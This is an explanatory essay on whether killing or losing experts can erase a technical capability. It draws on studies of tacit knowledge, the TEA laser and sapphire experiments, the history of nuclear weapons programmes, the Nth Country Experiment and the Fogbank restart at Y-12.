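# Whether killing experts can erase a technical capability

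## Tacit knowledge and the ways a skill can be lost

A technical capability is a group's ability to produce a working result, such as an engine that runs or a vaccine that protects, which takes more than knowing in principle how the thing works. Engineers and scientists record much of what they know in drawings, manuals and software, and build some of it into their tools, but newcomers can learn the rest only by working alongside experienced people. Governments have therefore killed scientists, expecting a rival's weapons programme to stall without them. Economists study similar losses, called "organisational forgetting", in factories whose experienced workers leave, and the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi have argued that nuclear weapons could undergo "uninvention" if the last people able to design them left no successors.

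The hardest version of the question is whether other competent people could make a certain device if everyone who knew how had died but every document about it survived. The answer depends on how much of the knowledge was explicit, meaning that somebody had put it into words, numbers, drawings or code that others can store and copy without the author. The rest is tacit. Nobody has written it down, perhaps nobody can, and people pass it on through shared practice. Carrigan (2007), in *Learning to build the bomb*, points out that a person can get tacit knowledge either by learning from someone who has it or through their own experience. The experts' deaths rule out only the first way.

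The idea of tacit knowledge comes from Michael Polanyi, an émigré chemist and philosopher in mid-twentieth-century Britain, whose slogan, as *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes it, was that "we can know more than we can tell". His example was a face, which we can pick out among a million without being able to explain how. Shapin, in *An Example of the Good Life*, adds that no cyclist can write instructions that would let a non-cyclist read them and ride off. Polanyi's slogan leaves open whether we cannot tell at the moment or can never tell. The difference matters a lot for a skill whose holders may die, because someone could have put the first kind of knowledge into words before their deaths.

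### A laser that nobody could build from the literature

Early in 1970 a Canadian defence laboratory announced a gas laser that ran at atmospheric pressure, when nobody else had got beyond about half an atmosphere. At high pressure an electrical discharge tends to collapse into an arc. The Canadians avoided this by sending very short pulses across the line of the beam, and the device became known as the TEA laser, for "transversely excited atmospheric pressure". The equipment was modest, and anyone who had built the simple version once could build another in a few days.

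In *The TEA Set*, the sociologist Harry Collins (1974) found seven British laboratories that had built a TEA laser or were trying to. He interviewed their scientists, then visited the five North American laboratories involved in bringing the technique to Britain. Nobody he spoke to had built a working laser from written sources alone, though several had tried, using preprints and internal reports as well as journal articles. Every laboratory that succeeded had learned from another that already had a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or an exchange of staff. Of the twelve transfers of knowledge he mapped, four involved a person moving for a long stay. Collins heard of two attempts to learn from someone who had all the particulars but had never built the laser, and both failed. Visiting a laboratory with a working laser did not guarantee success either, and visitors often went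 home, failed, and came back with more questions.

Part of the trouble was secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory told Collins that what you publish is "never enough to enable anyone else to do it", and scientists who felt they were competing answered a visitor's questions truthfully but volunteered nothing more. The builders also did not know which features of their own lasers mattered. One laboratory gave another a set of equations for the shape of the electrodes, along with the impression that they had to be machined very exactly, which the second laboratory found impossible. But another British group had built a working laser with electrodes filed roughly to shape from templates, and an American group had built one using lengths of aluminium banister rail.

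Collins gave the clearest case of a missing detail much later, in Physics Today's *Q&A* (2021). Someone working from a circuit diagram would naturally put the laser's heavy capacitor on the bench. The wire to the top electrode was then too long, so its inductance (its resistance to a sudden change in current) was too high and the laser did not fire. Someone who had visited a working laboratory built a metal frame to hold the capacitor close to the electrode, because that was how the other laser looked. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* makes a fair objection to calling this knowledge: in the early days nobody knew that the length of the wire mattered, and people got it right by copying working lasers. If all the builders had died, someone could therefore still have copied the short wire from a surviving laser, but not from the circuit diagram.

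The study only partly answers the hard version of the question. Every one of these laboratories could telephone somebody with a working laser, so none had much reason to spend years working from paper alone. Collins allowed that a group might reinvent the laser without reading anything, and a British government laboratory and a French one had come within six months of the Canadians on the more advanced version. Later articles were also better, and one included scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. When an American university laboratory set out to follow it, its scientists first rang the authors to ask whether the tolerances were really correct.

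### Sapphire, pork fat and patience

For about twenty years, a team at Moscow State University had reported that sapphire crystals ring for an extraordinarily long time, with a quality factor, or Q, as high as 400 million at room temperature. The higher the Q, the more slowly the vibration dies away. Physicists who wanted sapphire for the mirrors of gravitational-wave detectors tried to match this figure at Caltech, Stanford, Perth and Glasgow. Collins (2001), in *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire*, records that no one outside Moscow got past 100 million until the summer of 1999.

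The experimenter hangs a small cylinder of sapphire in a loop of thread inside a vacuum chamber, sets it ringing and watches the vibration fade. Any friction between the thread and the crystal drains energy and spoils the reading. The Russians had written in a book that a film of fat where the two touch was important, and had suggested pork fat, but they could not say how much to use. The crystal wobbles if there is too much grease, and the thread sticks and slips if there is too little. A Glasgow experimenter told Collins that he judged the amount by the look of the band of grease that the thread left behind. The Russian visitor also greased thread by running it across the bridge of his nose or behind his ear. The Glasgow group adopted the ear method and found that it worked only for people with the right sort of skin.

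In 1998 a Glasgow group spent a week in Moscow, and one of the Russians then spent a week in Glasgow, but neither visit produced a high reading. Over three more weeks the group tried twenty different suspensions on a crystal he had left with them, and failed again. He returned the next summer, and after another week of long days the reading passed 100 million. A member of the Glasgow group later also got a high reading at Stanford with no Russian present. The group's leader thought that, most of all, they had learned patience from the Russian, who would keep making tiny changes for days before he believed a low result.

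Work with contact succeeded in about a year, after several years of effort without it had failed. Contact therefore made a large difference, but to speed. In July 1999 an Australian group reported that it had independently replicated the Russian result, using tungsten wire instead of silk, and an American group reached high values in glass by an entirely different method.

### What dies with the holders

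In his 2010 book *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge*, Collins sorted tacit knowledge into three kinds according to what stops people from writing it down. In *Analysing Tacit Knowledge*, a reply to two reviewers, he concedes that his earlier studies had not distinguished the three, partly because they feel the same to the learner and mostly occur together.

Relational tacit knowledge could be put into words, but it stays tacit because somebody is keeping a secret or does not realise what the other person needs to hear. One of the reviewers, the physician Stephen Henry, gives an example in *A Clinical Perspective on Tacit Knowledge and Its Varieties* of a doctor who is running late and fails to notice that his patient is annoyed, though he could have noticed or she could have told him. By Collins's own later account, much of what the TEA laser builders had to learn was of this kind. When the holders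 of such knowledge die, their successors can recover it piece by piece, through trial and error or by taking apart a surviving device. The holders could have prevented most of the loss by answering an inquisitive outsider's questions beforehand.

Somatic tacit knowledge belongs to the trained body, as in balancing on a bicycle. It is tacit because of how human bodies and brains work, though in principle a scientist can explain it or an engineer can build a machine to do the same job. The eye for the right band of grease is probably partly somatic. Each person's somatic skill dies with them however they die, because every learner has to train their own body. A sudden death deprives beginners of a coach who can tell them early that a movement is wrong. Without a coach, they need more practice, waste more material, and need some way to tell for themselves when they have got it right.

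Collective tacit knowledge is what people absorb by living in a society, such as how to use a language or how much imperfection is acceptable in a loaf of bread. Henry remarks that a written procedure for diagnosing rashes is useful only to somebody who can already tell a rash from a bruise or a burn. Collins holds that nobody can make this kind of knowledge explicit, as far as anyone can foresee. Taber, in another review of the book, explains that Collins locates it in society rather than in individuals, so killing a few specialists would do little to destroy it. An attacker would have to destroy or scatter the whole community. No document could then restore the knowledge, and survivors from elsewhere would have to take up the practice again until they developed shared standards.

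In Collins's scheme, a handful of deaths is least likely to remove the knowledge that nobody can write down, and the knowledge most at risk from those deaths is the easiest to work out again. The sapphire case fits this pattern. Collins found no sign that deep, language-like knowledge had to travel from Moscow to Glasgow, because physicists in both places already shared it. The doubtful cases are crafts so specialised that their entire community is a few dozen people. The specialists are then nearly the same group as the society that upholds the standards, and Collins's scheme sets no minimum size for a collective.

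### People, documents, code and machines

A capability is therefore stored in people, documents, code and machines, and killing experts directly removes only the first. People hold all three kinds of tacit knowledge. Documents hold explicit knowledge, which readers can use if they have enough background. Code is also explicit, and a computer can run it for someone who could not have written it, but someone still has to judge whether to trust the output. Machines embody skill that remains usable even when the user, and sometimes the maker, cannot explain it.

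The shares usually shift over time from people towards equipment. *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013), an article for the CIA's journal, describes the early years of the cyclotron, a machine for accelerating atomic particles that Ernest Lawrence invented at Berkeley. Lawrence's group published many papers about it, yet other laboratories often could not build one without one of his students. When Merle Tuve, one of the outstanding experimental physicists of the 1930s, wanted a cyclotron in Washington, he brought in a Berkeley graduate to be sure of success. Today a firm can buy a sophisticated particle accelerator for industrial work.

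The polymerase chain reaction, or PCR, which makes many copies of a stretch of DNA, also came to depend less on individual skill. At first each laboratory relied on a technician with "golden hands" who could get the reaction to work. Then manufacturers standardised the procedure and built it into an instrument, so a new user now needs training on the instrument but no connection with Kary Mullis, who invented the method. The same change had begun with the TEA laser while Collins was still conducting his interviews, when one British laboratory whose own attempt had failed bought a finished laser from a Canadian firm.

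Once a skill has been built into an instrument, the death of every skilled user does little harm to the capability, because new users can learn from the manual and the supplier. The capability now depends on the people who make the instrument and its parts. A laboratory full of PCR machines could carry on for some years after the last person able to build one had died, but it would run into difficulty as the machines wore out, unless somebody took one apart in time and learned how to build it.

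### Permanent loss, reinvention and delay

The claim that deaths would "erase" a capability can mean three things. The first is permanent loss, in which nobody ever does the thing again. The second is reinvention, in which the skill disappears and new people recreate it by trial and error because too little survives to copy from. Their version may differ from the old one. The third is delay, in which some practitioners or half-trained apprentices remain, or somebody abroad can teach, and the work continues late and at greater cost.

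Permanent loss is the hardest of the three to prove, because nobody may have seriously tried to recover the skill. Reinvention and delay are better documented. Carrigan describes Iranian engineers who had the materials and plenty of information for making centrifuges, but their machines kept destroying themselves. The cause was a small detail of assembly practice that nobody had told them about. They found it on their own, after losing a number of centrifuges and probably some weeks. A large project has many gaps of that size and some bigger ones, which is why Dennis thinks that a weapons programme without the relevant tacit knowledge will fail more often at the start, cost more and take longer. He calls the lack of it a "show slower".

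People making a second attempt have the advantage of knowing the thing can be done. The Canadians built the first TEA laser despite written and spoken assurances that the principle could not possibly work, but everyone after them knew that it did. A physicist who used to build helium–neon lasers as laboratory projects told Collins that starting one took so much patience that a person who had not known it could work would never have believed it, but "once you know it will go you can do it". This knowledge supplies none of the missing details, but it changes how people interpret failure. If somebody has already succeeded, thirty failed runs look like bad technique rather than evidence against the idea. People also know which approach deserves their time and money, and which rival ones they can drop.

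The knowledge that a thing is possible can outlast the experts who did it, but it helps only if others believe it. Western physicists doubted the Moscow sapphire figures for years, partly because they had few ties to Russian science. The Glasgow group redoubled its efforts only after a week in the Moscow laboratory had convinced its members that the Russians were careful and honest. They then kept going through months of failure without ever having seen a high reading. People who had only a record left by dead strangers would have to be convinced by the record alone. That would be easier if it showed how hard the work had been. Collins suggests that scientists should routinely publish how many months and failed runs came before the first success, and how many runs a good result still takes. Even people who know that a thing is possible may fail to do it. One British group built what it took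 to be an exact copy of someone else's working TEA laser, could not get it to fire, and gave up.

### Death, retirement, emigration and dismissal

Few scientists have been deliberately killed, so most of the evidence about losing experts comes from cases where they retired, emigrated or lost their posts, which are only partly comparable to deaths.

An engineer who retires is usually near the end of a career, has often trained successors, and can still answer questions. In the sapphire case, the Glasgow group spent three weeks puzzling over a crystal their visitor had left them, then wrote to him in Moscow. He checked his laboratory's notebooks and found that this piece was not as good as he had said, which settled the puzzle. Retirement does harm when nobody is learning the work, and even then the harm comes slowly and with warning.

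Emigration moves a capability to another country and leaves the world's stock of skill about the same. The country that loses its scientists may be worse off than if they had died, since a rival may now employ them. It is hard to predict where emigrants will go. After 1991 Western governments feared that unemployed Soviet weapons scientists would leave in large numbers for states that wanted a bomb. Carrigan writes that this exodus never happened, though many of the scientists moved to the West.

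Dismissals can remove a large part of an institution's staff within a few months, so they show what happens when whole teams, including mentors and their students, leave at once. But the people dismissed are still alive and, if they are willing, can publish, teach elsewhere and write to former colleagues.

Killing is as sudden as dismissal and, unlike the other three, final. The victim cannot hand over work, answer a former colleague's questions, or use the skill in another country. Person for person, killing should therefore destroy at least as much knowledge as any of the others, and evidence from retirements and dismissals will tend to understate the harm that one death does. But assassins reach only a few people at a time, whereas a government can dismiss a thousand scientists by decree. After an assassination, colleagues who share most of the victims' knowledge are usually still at work.

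## Nuclear weapons design and the claim that it could be uninvented

Nuclear weapons design has had fewer practitioners than most modern crafts and has left more documents. *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (MacKenzie and Spinardi, 1995) argues that if design work stops and no new generation learns it from the old one, nuclear weapons will have been uninvented "in an important (though qualified) sense". Most people assume that the surviving documents make this impossible. The paper also disagrees with a group of prominent American defence scholars who compared the discovery of nuclear weapons to the discovery of fire, which nobody can undo.

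MacKenzie and Spinardi reasoned that textbook physics will survive anything short of a social catastrophe, because so many people have copied and stored it. But if designers also rely on tacit knowledge, then after a long enough break in design work their successors would have the physics, the diagrams and perhaps the old weapons, but could not simply copy them. They would have to reinvent the weapon, and there is no reason in principle why recreating the lost skills should be easier than creating them was. In the full essay, reprinted in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines* (1996), they put the necessary break at "say, two generations". They gave the figure as an example and did not derive it from any case.

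The claim that nuclear weapons could be uninvented depends on whether designers need tacit knowledge. The evidence came from wartime Los Alamos, interviews with American designers, and the histories of the countries that built the bomb later.

### Los Alamos and the designers' own account

When the Los Alamos laboratory opened in 1943, its physicists already had the idea of the bomb, and some thought the rest would be routine. Eugene Wigner advised Edward Teller not to join, saying that it would be easy to put a bomb together once the factories had produced the nuclear material. Robert Oppenheimer, the laboratory's future director, guessed in 1942 that three experienced theorists and about as many younger ones could solve the theoretical problems. The first plan for the laboratory had room for forty-three people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, its technical staff numbered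 about 3,000. Some were purifying plutonium, a job the planners could have given to the reactor site, but many were working on engineering problems that the physicists had expected to be simple. MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that this does not prove their point, because what the physicists lacked may have been explicit knowledge that metallurgists and engineers already had.

The interviews bear more directly on tacit knowledge. Between 1989 and 1991 the two sociologists asked nearly fifty current and retired staff of the weapons laboratories, including computing specialists, how they worked. They sought no security clearance and did not ask about particular weapons. By then, designers used computer programs called codes, 100,000 to a million lines long, to simulate explosions from well-established physics. But they did not rely on the codes alone. One designer said the codes accounted for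 95 per cent of the physical phenomena at best, and sometimes for only half. Designers thought a prediction "pretty good" if the measured yield came within 25 per cent of it. With experience, they learned which parts of a code to believe and which approximations would do no harm. One designer had tried to put this knowledge into a classified textbook and found it impossible because the subject was "too dynamic".

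Senior designers pass this judgement on to junior ones as they work together, and experienced colleagues reviewed every design before it went into production. The factories also needed this judgement, because parts picked up nicks and scratches during manufacture and assembly, and discarding or fully testing every damaged one would have cost far too much. The plants sent reports to the laboratories, where a designer decided whether the damage mattered. In the late 1980s designers at Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, dealt with 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system.

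Very few people could make such decisions. One interviewee counted about fifty good designers in the United States in the late 1980s and eighty at the peak, around 1976. Another put the late-1980s figure at about seventy, and Dennis gives fifty for the height of the Cold War. The counts probably differ because there is no agreed point at which someone becomes a full designer. A newcomer with a background in the right physics took about five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. A government that had lost all its designers would therefore have needed about a decade to replace them with people of the same standard, even if it had found someone to train them.

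The interviewees had a motive to stress their own judgement. Many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing, and the case for testing would weaken if computer codes could replace experience. MacKenzie and Spinardi looked for this bias, but found that the minority of laboratory staff who favoured a ban did not deny that tacit knowledge mattered. Neither did the computer specialists, who might have been expected to defend the codes. A more serious limit is that nearly all the interviewees had spent their careers on highly refined weapons, in which small changes can ruin performance. Such changes matter less in a basic, bulky weapon. The interviews are therefore good evidence that a modern arsenal depends on judgement, but weaker evidence that all nuclear weapons do.

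### Copying a bomb from documents and from memory

If explicit knowledge were enough, a country with the documents and the nuclear material could build a weapon without much trouble. MacKenzie and Spinardi compiled a chronology of the known programmes, and the five best-documented ones ran as follows.

| Country | Weapon development began | First atomic test | Years, roughly | Extended contact with people who had built one | Tried to copy an existing design |
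|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | 3 | No | No |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 1949 | 4 | No | Yes |
| Britain | 1947 | 1952 | 5 | Yes | Yes |
| France | 1955 | 1960 | 5 | No | No evidence of it |
| China | About 1955 | 1964 | 9 | No | No evidence of it |

The Soviet Union had the best documents. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a diagram and a detailed description of the first American bomb. *Notes on Dark Sun*, a commentary on Richard Rhodes's history of the hydrogen bomb, recounts that a Soviet physicist who joined the secret police's atomic department after the war found about 10,000 pages of reports in its safes, most of them classified American ones. Yuli Khariton, who led the design work, already had a Soviet design in progress but decided that it would be safer to copy the American bomb. He asked for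 seventy people, had to explain why he needed so many, and eventually needed many times that number. He recalled that Fuchs's information had not substantially reduced the experimental work, because Soviet scientists still had to do all the same calculations and experiments. Most of the trouble was in engineering and production, and in 1948 the project put an experienced mechanical engineer in charge of that work as Khariton's deputy.

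However, Soviet workers spent much of those four years creating a nuclear industry in a country devastated by war, which would have taken years even with perfect instructions. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede that nobody can tell how long the design work would have taken if the nuclear material had been available from the start. They also warn against concluding that designing a nuclear weapon takes a set number of years.

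Britain had people as well as information. More than twenty British scientists had worked at Los Alamos, some in central roles, but the US Atomic Energy Act ended the collaboration in 1946. They had left the written records behind, so when the British project began they compiled a working manual from memory. Fuchs, whose spying had given him an outstanding memory of the work, was particularly helpful. But the British had been scattered across the laboratory's divisions and had not worked on everything. They could list the parts of the bomb and explain clearly how it worked, but often did not know how to make a part. In 1944 planners had imagined a research establishment of fewer than 400 people for reactors and weapons together. By early 1952 the programme had more than 5,000 non-industrial staff, over 1,000 of them on weapons alone. The British bomb was also not an exact copy of the American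 one. The British thought it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon on board, so they changed the design in 1950 and again in 1951.

Britain had experienced staff and meant to copy an existing bomb, yet it took a year longer than the Soviet Union, which had no experienced staff. The most likely reason is that the Soviet project had higher priority. Stalin gave it everything it asked for, while other parts of the British state resisted releasing skilled workers and Britain had less to spend on producing nuclear material. The table is therefore a poor measure of how much experienced staff help, but it does show that three countries built a bomb without them.

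Livermore's early history is closer to a test of design skill alone, because the laboratory did not have to produce any nuclear material. The US government founded it in September 1952, and staff with the right clearances could read everything Los Alamos had written down. But few of them had worked on a nuclear weapon before, and the two laboratories were on bad terms. Livermore's first two tests, in March and April 1953, both failed. The first explosion was so weak that it left the tower supporting the device standing. Livermore's first successful test came in March 1955, two and a half years after its founding.

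That is probably the best available estimate of how long it takes to develop a team of designers who lack only experience, but it is rough. The Livermore designers deliberately avoided copying Los Alamos and tried unfamiliar materials, so a team content to repeat an old design might have needed less time. On the other hand, they could still ask Los Alamos for some technical help, which would be impossible if its designers were dead. MacKenzie and Spinardi also point out that the first tests in the Soviet Union, Britain, France, China and India all seem to have succeeded, which counts against their argument. People who had never worked with a successful design team could get a bomb right at the first attempt if their government gave them enough staff and time.

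Later programmes were still slow, although they had more explicit help and could buy much of their equipment. American officials have said that China gave Pakistan the detailed design of a bomb that had already worked in a test. By one account, the Pakistanis still took several years to master it, and an American official said that having a cookbook "doesn't mean that you can make a cake on the first try". Iraq searched the open literature thoroughly and bought furnaces, instruments and computer programs from Western firms, but it had not built a weapon by 1991, about fifteen years after it seems to have started. Its most serious shortage was of skilled people. It also lost time because an Israeli air raid in 1981 disabled the reactor that may have been meant to supply its plutonium, which forced it onto a more difficult route to nuclear material.

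### The Nth Country Experiment

Livermore also ran the best-known test of how far people can get from published material alone. By the 1960s several countries had the bomb, and the laboratory wanted to know how easily the next one, the "Nth country", could design its own. According to declassified papers quoted in Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb*, the aim was to see whether "a few capable physicists, unfamiliar with nuclear weapons" could produce a credible design from unclassified sources. The laboratory chose three physicists with recent doctorates because they were unfamiliar with the subject.

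The experiment ran from 1964 to 1967 and took about three person-years of work. The participants read the open literature and did their own calculations. When they needed an experimental result, they described the experiment they would have run, and weapons staff worked out what it would have shown and told them. They chose the more difficult of the two wartime types of bomb. The laboratory's experts judged their design credible.

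Three beginners with no contact with a weapons designer produced a paper design that experienced designers thought would work, which is the strongest evidence against a simple reading of the uninvention argument. If every weapons designer died, other physicists could probably produce a similar design on paper within a few years, and perhaps much sooner now that far more has been published and computers are much faster.

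But the physicists never had to make anything. Los Alamos, the Soviet Union and Britain all had the idea of the bomb early on and then needed years and thousands of people to build it, and the experiment left out nearly all of this work. Colleagues also gave the physicists answers that a real team would have to get from its own laboratory work. A real team has to find out for itself whether an unexpected reading comes from the design, the instrument or a badly made part, and Collins found that builders of the TEA laser were often stuck at this stage even with correct circuit diagrams. The experts who approved the bomb design also had decades of testing behind them at their own laboratory and at Los Alamos. If all of them had been dead, the three physicists would have had the same design but could have learned that it was good only by building and testing it.

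### Knowledge spread across specialties

In 2007, Benjamin Sims of Los Alamos disputed the idea that a few dozen designers carry weapons knowledge in their heads. He described that knowledge as spread over many specialties and said no single person has all of it. To make a weapon, the specialists must know whom to ask, what each group needs from the others and how far to rely on the answers. He treated this coordination as a skill in its own right and called it transactional knowledge.

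The reports on scratched parts show how knowledge of the weapon was divided. A plant worker who saw a scratch could not tell what it would do to the weapon. The designer could judge the effect, but would not have known about the damage unless the plant had a routine for reporting it. Dennis similarly says that the fifty designers were only one group, since machinists and assemblers had tacit knowledge of their own. Members of the British team brought home parts of the knowledge held at Los Alamos, but not the organisation that had joined those parts together, so they had to build another one.

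On this view, losing some designers would do less damage than their small number suggests. Much of what they knew would survive in neighbouring specialties, and longtime colleagues would know roughly what they would have said. But if a whole weapons establishment were scattered or killed, finding a good expert in each field would not be enough to replace it, because the new experts would also have to learn to work together, which they could do only on a real project. A long shutdown would break up the network of working relationships without harming anyone, while an attack on designers alone would leave most of it in place.

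Sims also objects that this knowledge changes rather than vanishes. For example, the United States stopped nuclear testing in the early 1990s, and Gusterson (2005), an anthropologist who studied the Livermore laboratory, describes scientists trying to train successors to look after devices they cannot test. Even the choice of a new epoxy for an ageing weapon could alarm a design team. Yet the work had also become more demanding in some ways, since the laboratories had to extract new information from forgotten test data of the 1950s and 1960s and design experiments to stand in for explosions. People with these skills know different things from the old designers, not simply less.

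MacKenzie and Spinardi had asked whether such a community could tell that its judgement was getting worse, and there was a precedent for their worry. From 1958 the United States suspended its tests for about three years. Staff who remembered the period said that confidence in the codes grew as the tests receded, particularly once some senior people had left. One said that "young folks really believe them if the old timers have left". When testing resumed, an explosion showed that the laboratories had badly underestimated how ageing affected their weapons, which cast doubt on much of the arsenal. By the 1990s those involved believed that they understood this effect well, and their codes were far better. But the episode shows that a group can keep its staff, documents and confidence while losing track of what it can do. Sims may be right that the knowledge only changed, but nobody could tell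 whether it had changed for the worse until there was another test.

### Slower, but rarely stopped

MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion enough to come close to Dennis's view. People rebuilding the bomb would know that it is possible, and this knowledge has already influenced governments, as when Britain's 1952 test undermined the French belief that only a superpower could manage such a project. They would also have less work to do, because the Manhattan Project pursued two materials and two types of bomb, while they could concentrate on one of each. People also learn relevant skills outside weapons laboratories. Nuclear power stations train them to handle nuclear materials and calculate how they behave, and other military and industrial work teaches much of the rest.

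There may also be a shortcut to the simplest weapons. A group that wanted only a crude device, and could buy the nuclear material instead of producing it, might need far less skill than the well-documented programmes, which all wanted a first bomb that would lead to a more advanced arsenal and spent heavily to make sure it worked. The two sociologists wrote in a 1995 newspaper article, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, that nothing in their research ruled this out, and that South Africa had taken such a route to some extent. Other experts have doubted it, and a later, more cautious analysis, co-signed by a leading proponent of the idea, still holds that people without hands-on experience would run into serious problems. If the shortcut works, the deaths of all the designers would do little to stop others from building the simplest weapons.

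Dennis's phrase "show slower" implies that a weapons programme without the tacit knowledge will still probably finish. A country that has the resources, the time and a civil nuclear industry, and makes the bomb a priority, is hard to stop, and he gives North Korea as the example. He values the delay because it gives diplomacy and economic pressure time to work. He also points out that the designers of the first bomb had no tacit knowledge of bombs, though they had long practice in neighbouring fields, which in the 1930s often included a boyhood spent building and repairing radio sets. A country that has lost its weapons designers but kept its physicists, chemists and engineers is in much the same position, but has the great advantage of knowing that a bomb can be built. Some governments have tried to cause such a delay by killing scientists, as in Iran.

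The delay could matter more after disarmament than during an arms race. MacKenzie and Spinardi compare tacit knowledge to friction, which slows movement and can steady something otherwise unstable. After a long break, rebuilding an arsenal might take so much work, especially if nuclear material had to be produced again, that intelligence agencies and inspectors would notice the effort before it succeeded.

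Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the irreversibility of disarmament as a matter of degree. At one end, a state dismantles its warheads but keeps the components and everything needed to reassemble them. Further along, it gives up the means of production. At the far end, it may also have to restrict or close civil reactors and fuel plants, because these preserve materials and skills that a weapons programme could use. He accepts that nobody can guarantee that disarmament will be permanent, because a state that wanted the weapons back regardless of time and cost would probably get them.

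In Ritchie's framework, a weapons complex consists of materials, skills, institutions and shared beliefs about what the weapons are for, and it lasts only as long as people keep these connected. If production stops but all four survive, Ritchie calls the decline weak, and a government can reverse it fairly easily. Decline is strong when the elements themselves are gone, for example because the skilled people have died or the state has destroyed the equipment, and reversing it is then very hard, though still possible. Killing designers attacks only the skills, and it may strengthen the belief that the country needs the weapon. Disarmament of the kind Ritchie describes works on all four elements. The beliefs may be the most important, since a society that has come to see nuclear weapons as shameful would have to change its mind before anybody tried to relearn the skills.

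His main example is the United States in the 1990s, which had no intention of disarming. After the Soviet Union collapsed, senior officials lost interest in nuclear weapons, careers in the field became less attractive, and Congress grew worried about the loss of expertise at the laboratories. Critics called this "erosion by design" and warned that it would end in unilateral disarmament if nobody stopped it. The government stepped in to reverse the decline before it became severe, but the American complex had already lost some of its production skills, including those needed to make Fogbank, a classified warhead material.

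## Fogbank, Liberty ships and the L-1011 airliner

The people who made Fogbank retired or took other jobs after the US government stopped ordering the material. When the government wanted more, the Tennessee site that had made it in the 1980s could not at first produce any that was usable. Losses of this kind are far more common than assassinations, and for some of them auditors and economists have measured how long a restart took, what it cost, and how fast a factory loses experience when output falls.

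### Restarting from a few records

Closing the Fogbank plant made sense at the time. By the early 1990s the United States had stopped building the W88, its newest warhead, and nobody yet planned to refurbish the older ones. The Y-12 site stopped making Fogbank, and the government later dismantled the plant, except for a small pilot plant that had made test quantities.

In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories and factories, set out to keep the W76, a warhead carried by submarine missiles, in service for another twenty to thirty years. This required new Fogbank. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in *Nuclear Weapons* (2009) that NNSA had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and that almost all the staff who knew how to make it had retired or left.

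NNSA knew this, and ranked Fogbank among the programme's highest risks from the start. It planned to open a new plant early enough to leave two years for relearning the process. Meanwhile, staff would practise in the pilot plant, and the laboratories would consider a substitute that was easier to make.

The new plant opened about a year late. It was the first new manufacturing building at Y-12 in thirty years, and the contractor underestimated how long it would take to train and certify staff and calibrate the instruments. NNSA and the contractor also disagreed about which safety rules applied, until NNSA imposed stricter ones late in the project. The manager of the warhead programme could not settle the dispute because a different part of the organisation ran construction.

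The pilot plant ran from 2000 to 2003, when NNSA moved the money to other warheads. Funding resumed in 2004, and the staff discovered that certain techniques greatly affected the product's quality. But they did less of this work than NNSA had planned.

NNSA dropped the substitute almost immediately. The Navy preferred Fogbank, which had been used in nuclear tests, and the computer models of the time could not prove that a substitute would behave the same way. NNSA was also confident that it could make Fogbank because it had done so before, although it had warned in a review of an earlier refurbishment that the assumption "we did it before so we can do it again" is often wrong.

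In March 2007 NNSA found problems in the final batches of Fogbank. It declared a "Code Blue", which made the material a priority for all the laboratories and plants involved, but still missed the September 2007 deadline for the first refurbished W76. That warhead was completed in September 2008.

GAO put the extra cost at $69 million. Only $22 million of that went on solving the Fogbank problem. Another $23 million went on reviving the substitute, and $24 million on keeping the Texas assembly plant on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice while they had no warheads to assemble. The total leaves out the planned cost of the new Fogbank plant, and the Navy had to replace ageing parts in warheads it had expected to retire.

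### The impurity

Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the W76, published its own account in its *Nuclear Weapons Journal* in 2009. According to the summary in TWZ's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, most of the people from the original production were no longer available, so the new team reconstructed the process from historical records. Following those records gave them a bad product because their Fogbank was too pure.

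The original process had left a small amount of an impurity in the material. The impurity slightly changed the material's structure, and a later manufacturing step depended on that change. Nobody in the 1980s knew this, so nobody had written it down, tested for it or controlled it. The modern plant cleaned its ingredients more thoroughly and removed too much of the impurity. The new team noticed that some of its failures resembled ones the original scientists had recorded, so the old plant had probably had occasional trouble from the same cause without finding it.

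The team traced the bad batches to the difference between the two processes. It then worked out how much of the impurity the product needed, added it in a separate step and monitored the level. The revised process passed qualification in 2008.

The original makers therefore did not know which feature of their process mattered. Even if all of them had still been at work in 2007, none could have told the new team to put the impurity back, though they might have helped, for instance by recognising the failures or by insisting on the old cleaning method out of habit. The decisive feature was built into the old equipment and ingredients and was lost with them. Builders of the TEA laser similarly got the length of a short wire right by copying a working laser before anybody understood why the length mattered, but Y-12 had no working production line left to copy.

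Closing the Fogbank plant destroyed this piece of knowledge while everyone who had worked there was still alive. Killing the staff of a running plant might not have destroyed it, provided that their replacements changed nothing. But replacements without experienced colleagues would be more likely to change something, perhaps to make the process cleaner or safer, and would not know that the change was risky.

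### Whether anyone had forgotten anything

NNSA disputed the auditors' account in a set of questions and answers published in August 2009, which the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009) reprints in full. The agency denied that it had forgotten the recipe or lost the knowledge of how to make the material. It said it had faced the expected difficulties of starting any complex production from scratch, and that the retirement of experienced staff had "further complicated" the task. It also described the new Fogbank as at least as good as the old.

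The two versions differ less than they seem to, since in both the experienced people had gone and their absence made the work harder. NNSA is right that it still had a recipe, since the new team worked from one. But that recipe was incomplete, even when the original staff were using it successfully.

It is harder to settle how much of the delay came from lost skill. GAO blamed management for most of it, noting that the plant's one-year delay in opening almost exactly matched the programme's. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation read the audit the same way. Lewis (2009), in *Revisiting the W76-1 SLEP*, also thought the agency had managed Fogbank badly, and attributed a further delay in 2009, which the press had linked to Fogbank, to a different component.

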